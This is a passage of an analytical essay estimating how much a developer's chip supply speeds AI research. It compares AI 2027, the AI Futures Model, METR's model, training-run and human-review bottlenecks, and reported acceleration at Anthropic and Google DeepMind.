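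Suppose that the whole difference came from chips, and that speed is proportional to the number of chips raised to some power. Half the pace with half the chips implies an exponent of 1, so doubling a lab's chips would double its speed. The multipliers imply an exponent of log 2.5 ÷ log 2, or about 1.3, so doubling the chips would multiply its speed by 2.5. Both exponents are much higher than the one in the takeoff forecast, where cutting compute to a tenth leaves 40% of the speed. That implies an exponent of 0.4, so halving compute would leave 76%.

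DeepCent's two-month lag can explain the gap without any difference in chips. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, the same as DeepCent's in August. If DeepCent had as many chips as OpenBrain but were two months behind, its multiplier would still be 10 when OpenBrain's was 25. Total progress, which includes both algorithms and compute growth, would then be 5.5 times the normal rate at DeepCent and 13 times at OpenBrain, so DeepCent would move at 42% of OpenBrain's pace.

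A shortage of chips may have caused the lag. DeepCent stole OpenBrain's newest model in February, so the two then had the same model. By August, DeepCent had reached the level OpenBrain reached in June. It therefore took six months to make the progress OpenBrain made in four, which is two-thirds of the pace and implies an exponent of about 0.6. This comparison is fairer because it measures both developers over the same range of capability. It is still rough, because DeepCent was slowed by the time it needed to get the stolen model running efficiently and sped up by a spy who kept sending it OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets.

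The scenario doesn't derive DeepCent's speed from its chips. The compute shares come from a forecast of chip supply, but the half pace, the two-month lag and the multiplier of 10 appear to be judgments about what would be plausible. They help make the story consistent, but they aren't independent evidence that twice the chips means twice the speed.

In the story, US officials consider seizing other American companies' data centers for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's research would then go 2.5 times as fast with an exponent of 1, but only 1.4 times as fast with an exponent of 0.4.

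### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the takeoff forecast with the AI Futures Model, which calculates research speed from a lab's resources instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. The model treats coding labor and research taste separately. Coding labor, from people and AI, helps a lab run experiments faster, while research taste determines how much the lab learns from each one.

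The model's median elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute is about 0.87, just below 1, which limits how much extra labor alone can speed up research. As a lab automates more of its coding, experiment compute increasingly limits its progress, and further improvements in coding matter less. The lab can still speed up by improving its research taste, which makes every experiment more valuable.

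Better research taste could outweigh a moderate difference in chips. Lifland's median estimate in August 2026 was that the best researcher gets 4 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, up from his earlier estimate of 3.7 times. If the leader's AI had the best researcher's taste and the follower's AI had the median researcher's, the follower would need about four times as many experiments to make the same progress.

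Runaway acceleration is also less likely in the new model than in AI 2027. In AI 2027, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, a leader needs more chips or better coding to keep accelerating, so a small early lead is less likely to become an enormous one.

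### What a tenth of the chips would do

The online analysis *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of this model and comes closest to calculating a follower's speed. It considers a lab that loses nine-tenths of the chips it uses for experiments, running AI researchers and training. The analysis estimates that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability, would take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

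The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software makes each later unit of training count for more. The analysis treats a model's capability as the total computation used to train it, with each unit weighted by how efficient the lab's software was at the time. After losing chips, the lab keeps its model but can add to it only a tenth as fast. Its software keeps improving, though more slowly, so progress partly recovers until capability and software efficiency are growing at the same rate.

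Suppose the cut divides the lab's chips by k and its research effort by m, and β measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Following the steps of the analysis, the lasting slowdown is

**(m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))**

For example, if k = 10, m = 4 and β = 1, the slowdown is √40, or about 6.3 times. The slowdown is close to m, or 4 times, when β is near zero, and approaches k, or 10 times, as β gets very large. With fewer chips, the lab needs more efficient software to reach the same capability, and a high β makes that extra efficiency harder to achieve.

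A tenfold cut in compute that slows progress sixfold corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78. If the same exponent holds for smaller cuts, a lab that lost half its chips would move at about 58% of its former pace.

The analysis compares a lab with all its chips to the same lab with a tenth of them. A real follower could do better than the reduced lab by copying the leader's algorithms. It could also do worse, because the analysis assumes that a lab can always keep improving its existing model. Some advances require training a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

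Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a similar change to the main model in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Earlier versions applied each software improvement to all of a lab's past training, as if the lab could upgrade its old training runs without any new training. The updated model accounts for the training needed to use an improvement, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

### METR's simpler model

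The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, has eight. In this model, software efficiency S improves at the rate

**growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β**

L is the number of human researchers, C is the lab's compute and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much progress depends on labor and on compute, and β has the same meaning as before. As the lab's compute and software improve, f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

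The number of AI researchers doesn't appear in the formula. Kwa assumes that AI finishes the tasks it can do so quickly that those tasks never hold up the research, and that people spend all their time on the rest. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, a lab has ten times as many people for each remaining task. In this model, a developer with more chips gains from having more compute for research and from training models that can do more of the work, but not from running extra copies.

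Kwa gives labor between 12% and 35% of the combined weight, which puts ζ between 0.52 and 0.88. If a follower has the same staff, software and level of automation as the leader but half the chips, it will progress at 54% to 70% of the leader's pace. Having half the chips would also slightly reduce the follower's automation. With values near the middle of Kwa's ranges, if the leader's AI can do 90% of the tasks, the follower's can do about 88%, and the follower progresses at about 59% of the leader's pace.

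The table compares the research speeds that the forecasts imply for a developer with half the chips. The scenario states its half pace directly, and the other speeds are calculated from each source's figures.

| Source of the estimate | Exponent on chips | Pace with half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff forecast, from the adjusted poll | 0.4 | 76% |
| AI 2027, from February to August | 0.6 | 67% |
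| METR's model, with equal automation | 0.52 to 0.88 | 54% to 70% |
| Analysis of a tenfold cut | 0.78 (0.54 to 0.90) | 58% (53% to 69%) |
| AI 2027, stated pace in August | 1 | 50% |
| AI 2027, multipliers in August | 1.3 | 40% |

Kwa's model roughly agrees with the AI Futures Model, but the two aren't independent because he based his on it. He calls his parameter values educated guesses. He also leaves out research taste, so a follower with a much worse AI model would be slower than his formula implies.

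These figures all compare two developers at a similar level of capability. Over longer periods, how fast each stock grows matters as well as its size. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. A follower whose stock was always half the leader's would grow its compute at the same rate as the leader, so in that model it would stay behind but not fall further behind.

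### Why America Wins

AI Futures Project defended the scenario's view of the race in a blog post, *Why America Wins*, which argues that "it all comes down to compute". The post estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15%, and everyone else had 10%.

This five-to-one advantage is much smaller when we compare individual projects. The post estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. It assumes that China would gather two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's total, into one national project, while the leading US company would have 15–20%. The leader would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the follower. On this basis, the post predicts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028, though this lag is another judgment and isn't calculated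 from the ratio of chips.

In the post's argument, algorithms matter less than chips because they are hard to keep secret. Companies can learn from one another's publications and products, hire one another's researchers, or steal the algorithms. If both sides have similar algorithms, the side with more chips should have the advantage.

The post also argues that having two to four times as much research talent would do little to make up for China's smaller supply of chips. It cites the takeoff forecast's result that about 1,000 times as much talent, all as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. On that scale, the post says, China's advantage "barely even registers".

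The forecast's own numbers don't support this conclusion very well. In its second method, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress three times as fast. At the same rate of diminishing returns, having two to four times as many would make it 1.25 to 1.6 times as fast. With the forecast's exponent of 0.4, twice the chips would make progress only 1.3 times as fast, so the talent advantage could cancel out the chip advantage. With the later exponent of 0.78, twice the chips would make it 1.7 times as fast, and the developer with more chips would still be slightly ahead.

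A better argument for the post's conclusion is that a large human staff is an advantage only while research depends on people, whereas chips remain useful after AI takes over the work.

The post's other evidence is that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. If labor and compute had an elasticity of substitution of 1, and OpenAI divided its research budget efficiently, that ratio would give compute about 86% of the weight. But the ratio is only a loose guide to research spending, because OpenAI also uses much of its compute to serve customers.

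In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute. One analysis they cite put the best Chinese models about four months behind, though they suspected the true gap was larger. But AI 2027 had predicted that China would begin merging its AI companies' research by mid-2026, and they saw no sign that it had. Whether this merger happens matters more for the follower's speed than China's total compute does. If China's chips stay divided among many companies, its leading developer will have far less than 10% of world compute, and the ratio between the two leading projects will be much greater than two to one.

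### A slower plan and a faster forecast

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which governments stop the race. Humanity delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

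Making research public would remove much of the leader's advantage in algorithms, so differences in chips would account for more of the remaining gap. But a political agreement would control how fast anyone could move, so the plan's timeline is not a forecast of how fast developers with different chip stocks would progress in free competition.

The group's latest forecast is for a world without such an agreement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The 1.7 figure covers total progress, so it isn't directly comparable with a progress multiplier, which covers only algorithmic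 progress.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by the AI Futures Model's authors had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. When they kept only the model's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

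The surprise is also a reason to be cautious about the model's estimate of how much chips matter. The authors considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. If AI labor helps more than they assumed, a follower with few chips but a good model might be slowed by less than the estimated sixfold. But METR may have overestimated AI's contribution, which would explain part of the error. The 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power 0.8, and replacing the 0.8 with Tadepalli's figure of 44% for AI's share would give only about 1.4.

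Lifland and colleagues also warn that if a US company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. With the stolen model, a Chinese developer would have AI researchers as good as the leader's, but it would still have to run them and all their experiments on its own chips.

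## What slows research when copies and chips are both plentiful?

A developer that stole its rival's best model and had just as many chips would still have to wait for its next training run to finish. It would also need people to decide what to work on and to judge the results, and its models might need to learn things that can only be found outside its data centers. Extra copies and chips do little to shorten some of these delays, which could slow even a developer with plenty of both.

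### Waiting for a training run

In early 2025 a leading model took about three months to train, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). More chips can shorten a run, but with diminishing returns, because training is a sequence of steps. In each step the model processes a batch of examples, then the software adjusts the model's parameters. The next step can't begin until this is done.

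A lab with more chips can use bigger batches and so take fewer steps. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes how this stops helping beyond a *critical batch size*. If the batch is k times the critical size, reaching a given level of performance takes

**(1 + 1/k) × the minimum number of steps, and (1 + k) × the minimum number of examples.**

Suppose a lab doubles both its chips and its batch size, so that each step takes as long as before. The run becomes 45% shorter if the batch started at a tenth of the critical size, 25% shorter if it started at the critical size, and less than 5% shorter if it started at ten times the critical size.

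Splitting the model into smaller pieces across more chips can also speed up each step. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) projects that eight times as many chips would make each step 3.75 times as fast for a model with 70 billion parameters. Splitting the model further wouldn't help.

The minimum length of a training run is still far below three months. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives it as 4 × the number of layers × the number of steps × a small unavoidable delay. With 100 layers, a million steps and a delay of 10 microseconds, that is a little over an hour. But training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in that time would require about 75 million H100s, even if they all ran at 40% of peak speed.

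Labs therefore have some choice over how long a training run lasts. Eth and Davidson describe this choice as a compromise between the price of compute and the value of finishing early. During a software intelligence explosion, a model could be out of date by the time a long run finished, so labs would have good reason to prefer shorter runs. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing, which depends on how quickly hardware and software improve.

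Labs could shorten runs by using some of their efficiency gains to save time. In Eth and Davidson's example, a run takes two months and better algorithms then make training 30 times as efficient. The lab could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If it could do this every time, the runs would last 60 days, 20 days, 7 days and so on, or about 90 days in total. Labs could also avoid long runs by making improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and short fine-tuning, or by changing parts of an existing model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they accept that all these methods might fail.

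### How long is the delay?

Forethought roughly estimates that having to retrain AI from scratch makes acceleration take about 20% longer. Without retraining, it estimates that AI software must double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, the lab needs a sixth doubling to make the training run half as long. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the lab needs two, so retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios.

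A second model gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI research becomes fully automated while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the model's progress becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
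|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

As in the analysis of a tenfold cut in chips, the lab keeps training its existing model with its latest algorithms. This adds little at first because the new training is small compared with the 100 days already done. The model's total training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows only 1.6-fold after 60 days and 13-fold after 200 days. Waiting probably causes only part of the delay, since the lab also gives half its compute to retraining, which leaves less for research.

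The 20% figure is more plausible if labs shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, and the threefold delay if automation arrives suddenly. Both estimates assume that halving a run's computation halves its time. That should hold if better algorithms let a model learn from fewer examples, because training then takes fewer steps. If better algorithms instead make the model smaller, and delays between chips already limit how fast each step runs, the run might hardly get shorter.

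Limits on training speed only partly reduce the advantage of having more chips. For a lab well below the critical batch size, doubling the chips still cuts training time nearly in half. Near the limits, a chip-rich lab would finish only slightly earlier than a chip-poor one, but it could use its extra chips to train a bigger model in the same time.

### Work that waits for people

According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI companies in general still have people set research priorities and judge results, as OpenAI does. People may also have to approve important changes, such as giving a new model access to the company's systems.

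Such work limits research in the same way as steps that have to happen in sequence. If 10 days of a 100-day project are human work that AI can't speed up, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however many copies the lab runs. In general, if people do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast, the overall speed is

**1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)**

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speed and how much a lab would gain from doubling its chips, assuming that this also doubles s. That assumption is generous, because copies partly duplicate one another's work.

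| Speed of the AI's part | Overall speed, 10% human | Gain from twice the chips | Overall speed, 1% human | Gain from twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 31% | 9.2 | 83% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4% | 50 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.4% | 91 | 5% |
| Unlimited | 10 | None | 100 | None |

If people still do 10% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, a rival with half the chips would be only slightly slower. The remaining human work therefore narrows the gap between chip-rich and chip-poor developers if both have similar staff and equally capable AI. The tenfold limit on the research speedup applies only if nothing can make up for a shortage of human work. Tadepalli's model has a much higher ceiling because it allows some substitution between tasks.

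Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyzes about 207,000 research sessions, estimates a similar ceiling for academic research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science in the study's scenarios. Automating every step that isn't physical would raise output at most 15- or 16-fold. In the formula above, that ceiling would correspond to people doing about 6% of the work. These scenarios depend on assumptions and are not forecasts, and academic computer science may be a poor guide to a frontier lab.

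More copies can also mean more work for humans. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who do nothing but check AI work, and each agent's daily output takes 15 minutes to check. In an eight-hour day, they can check the output of 32,000 agents. If the lab doubles its chips and runs 64,000 agents, half of the work goes unchecked unless the researchers check twice as fast.

Surveys of scientists suggest that checking AI output takes substantial time. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists follow up on about a third of their ChatGPT requests to clarify, check or revise the answer, and do so more often when a request needs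 more expertise. AI could take over some of this checking, but copies that share the same blind spots may miss each other's mistakes.

### Will the human share shrink?

The usual reply to the 10% example is that the 10% won't stay fixed. If AI learns nine-tenths of the remaining human work, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. Chips would then matter more again, and the gain from doubling them in the table's second row would rise from 4% to 33%.

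Most participants in CSET's workshop expected AI to contribute more and more to AI research, and there was broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for. The disagreement was over what happens to the remaining human work, and CSET describes four possibilities:

- **Explosion:** AI automates a growing share of the research, each advance helps to automate more, and the speedup goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times.
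- **Fizzle:** the human share keeps falling, but further improvements become so hard to find that AI's abilities level off anyway.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks, such as inventing whole new research programs, stay out of AI's reach and limit the overall speed.
- **Expanding pie:** as AI takes over old tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of human work. Research may go very fast, but people remain essential.

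Skeptics and people who expect fast progress can both explain away evidence against their views. When CSET wrote its report, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A skeptic could attribute this to limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once the tools were fixed. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks looks like the start of an explosion unless those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. In that case, rapid progress on them only means that AI sooner reaches the tasks it can't do.

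CSET suggests watching whether researchers have to keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would support the expanding-pie view. It also suggests tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, and then to proposing ideas and setting strategy. Full automation depends on that last step, so the most important evidence may come late.

The human share could also fall because people review less of AI's work. CSET expects competition to push companies to automate quickly, leaving less time for review. A lab that stopped checking results would appear to work faster, but it might build on more mistakes.

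### Information from outside the data center

Some research needs information that no amount of computation at the lab can produce. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) studied science as a whole, analyzing 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveying 637 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

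Most experiments in AI research run on computers, unlike those in biology or chemistry. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that computational fields can do the whole research cycle digitally, though they still need computing power, good data and people to check results. In an AI lab, the later stage is therefore often a queue of experiments waiting for chips. A developer with many chips can shorten that queue, so this part of the finding doesn't suggest that its advantage is smaller.

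Extra chips help less with getting expert data. Labs pay specialists to demonstrate difficult work and to build *training environments*, simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the head of one company that builds these environments says a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can make them. For example, environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions need people who are very good at attacking models, and few such people are available to hire.

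Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research but would be less serious afterward. Once AI is better than human experts, it can't improve by copying them, so it has to create better examples itself. It also has to learn techniques it has just invented, without the millions of tutorials and programs that taught it the old ones. Davidson expects both problems to slow each stage of progress by roughly the same proportion. If three stages would have taken 8, 4 and 2 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 6 and 3 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

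This depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each stage, so that the three stages took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 12 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Davidson's reason for expecting a constant handicap is plausible, since every new technique arrives without tutorials, but nobody has yet observed these stages.

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, expects longer delays. He told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that take real-world experience to learn, from choosing experiments to running huge computing clusters. Much of the necessary data doesn't exist because the knowledge is in people's heads. Collecting it would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and such setbacks could add several years. This may be less of a problem in AI research than elsewhere because, as CSET points out, frontier companies can easily collect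 data on their own work. They have much less data on other industries, so they might automate AI research and still struggle to use the resulting systems elsewhere.

If a few experts or slow physical tests limit research, a developer with twice as many chips as its rival still has to wait about as long. The need for expert data therefore tends to narrow the gap between developers, although a richer developer may outbid a poorer one for the same specialists.

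User feedback is different because serving customers takes chips. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* objects that AI 2027 leaves almost no time to learn from products in wide use. It gives an example from Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco. Waymo's idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night, and engineers discovered the problem only after large numbers of cars were in use.

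A developer with more chips can serve more customers and learn of such problems from them sooner, which may add to its advantage as long as it keeps serving them. In AI 2027's compute forecast, only 13% of the leading lab's chips serve customers by the end of 2027. A rival with half as many chips could serve as many people by using 26% of its chips for customers, but that would leave it even fewer for research.

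## Do the developers with the most chips progress fastest today?

If chips were the main limit on research, the developers with the most chips should already be improving their models fastest. The record so far is only a partial test, because AI does a growing share of AI research but not all of it, and developers keep their chip budgets and much of their progress secret. In what they have disclosed, progress doesn't simply follow chip count. Anthropic probably had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, yet an outside evaluator found that its progress has roughly doubled in speed.

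### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz's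 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 without the newest internal models, and that someone who looked only at public models could see one large jump and otherwise no change in the trend.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

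METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public can't check that finding or much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers.

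Training runs are only one way that chips contribute to progress. Experiments use chips too, which is why Tadepalli gives AI less than half the credit for the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the answer depends on them. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
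2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute also grows as usual, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

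Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But if experiment compute had also risen to twice its expected level, the labor needed would fall from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times, by the formula in the second step. The benchmark scores would be the same either way, so we can't use them to work out how much of the speedup came from AI researchers and how much from extra chips for experiments.

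### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and more organizational investment.

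Argon is some evidence that chips matter, although the evidence rests on DeepMind's own explanation of one model. It is weaker evidence that chips speed up *research*, because a developer can get a better model by spending more on the training run even if its researchers are making discoveries no faster.

In a later interview, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This and the October report can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort each year to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. A lab can also release models more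 often without improving them faster.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Change in pace | About twice as fast | No significant change |
| Who assessed it | METR, using Anthropic's data | Google DeepMind |
| Explanation offered | AI help, for about 80% of the acceleration | Compute and organizational investment, for Argon's above-trend score |

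Both assessments compare a developer with its own past, so neither shows which developer is improving faster. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and DeepMind's gained 20. If Anthropic's pace then doubled and DeepMind's stayed the same, both would gain 20 points a year. METR acknowledges that an unusually slow earlier period could have made Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was.

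### How different are their chip stocks?

The chip counts in the table come from Epoch AI, and their ranges overlap so much that we can't be sure whether DeepMind or Anthropic had more chips. If the central estimates are right, DeepMind had about a third more. The analysis of a tenfold cut in compute implied an exponent of about 0.78, and with that exponent a third more chips would make research only about 25% faster. Differences in staff, algorithms or the choice of benchmarks could easily hide an effect of that size.

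The order may also have changed since. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and in May 2026 it rented a data center with nearly a quarter as many chips as it had at the end of 2025. DeepMind's growth is harder to estimate because the company shares Google's hardware.

OpenAI had the largest chip stock of the three, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that it spent about twice as much as Anthropic on R&D compute in 2025. That extra spending was evidently not enough to give OpenAI a clear lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index and roughly ties with OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's.

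Rapid growth in Anthropic's chip stock doesn't explain the acceleration by itself. If the stock had also been quadrupling every year before October 2025, that growth would already have contributed to the earlier pace of progress. For chips to explain the acceleration, the stock would have to grow faster than before, chips would have to be moved from serving customers to research, or AI researchers would have to be able to do more with each chip.

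### Small training runs and large research budgets

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. But he also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

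By a rough calculation, those training runs are small compared with Anthropic's chip stock. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, all the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have done 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days, less than 1% of a year. Anthropic could have trained several such models and still had almost all its chip time left for customers, experiments and running AI researchers.

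Kaplan's statements are therefore compatible, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require chips. For example, two labs might each train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but one has ten times as much compute for experiments, finds better training methods and ends up with a better model. An accounting based on training compute would attribute the whole difference to algorithms because the final runs were the same size, even though the better methods came partly from having more chips.

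Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who similarly observes that much of the industry's acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. The size of a developer's largest training run is therefore a poor measure of its research resources. The number of experiments it can run would be a better measure, but developers rarely publish that number.

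We can't tell from this evidence how many more discoveries a lab would make with twice the chips. Compute could be the most important resource and still have steeply diminishing returns. Kaplan's disclosures mainly rule out the argument that chips can't matter much if algorithms produce most of the progress.

### OpenAI's compute and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tries to put numbers on both ways that chips contribute. It links OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In the study's model, more training compute lengthens the tasks directly, while more experiment compute leads to better algorithms, which make each unit of training compute more effective:

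**growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)**

**growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experiment compute**

The 0.454 comes from Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, two openly available model families. Models within a family use roughly the same algorithms, so comparing them shows the effect of training compute. One of the study's calculations uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI, about 0.95.

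With these values, training a model with ten times the compute makes the tasks it can complete 2.8 times as long. Running ten times as many experiments improves the algorithms, which makes the tasks another 2.7 times as long. A lab that did both would get tasks about 7.7 times as long, so nearly half the benefit of extra chips would be counted as algorithmic progress.

The study implies that algorithms have made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 37 times. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in time horizon at the central estimate and about 70% at the top of the interval, which would fit Kaplan's view that algorithms dominate. The central estimate might be too low if outside researchers have increasingly overestimated the compute behind new models, because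 some progress from algorithms would then have been attributed to compute.

However, the apparent effect of chips depends heavily on the study's assumption that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. If human staff are included too, halving the growth rate of compute would reduce the growth rate of time horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than the original 50%. That version still leaves out AI systems that do research.

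The data can't test the assumption very well. OpenAI's compute, staff and accumulated knowledge all grew together over those years, and almost anything that grew exponentially would fit the same trend. Something other than compute also seems to have been important. If OpenAI's R&D compute grew fourfold a year, like its chip stock, the two formulas predict that time horizons would grow about 3.4-fold a year, but the time horizon of leading models has grown nearly sevenfold a year since 2023. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, may explain some of the difference, because they improved efficiency far more than most innovations.

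Forecasts are even more sensitive to the details than this comparison suggests. Slower compute growth delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by two years in the study's main version, and by seven years in a version where training compute has diminishing returns.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

The three largest developers have chip stocks too similar for a good test, but some others have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with about a tenth of a leading lab's compute stay competitive. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

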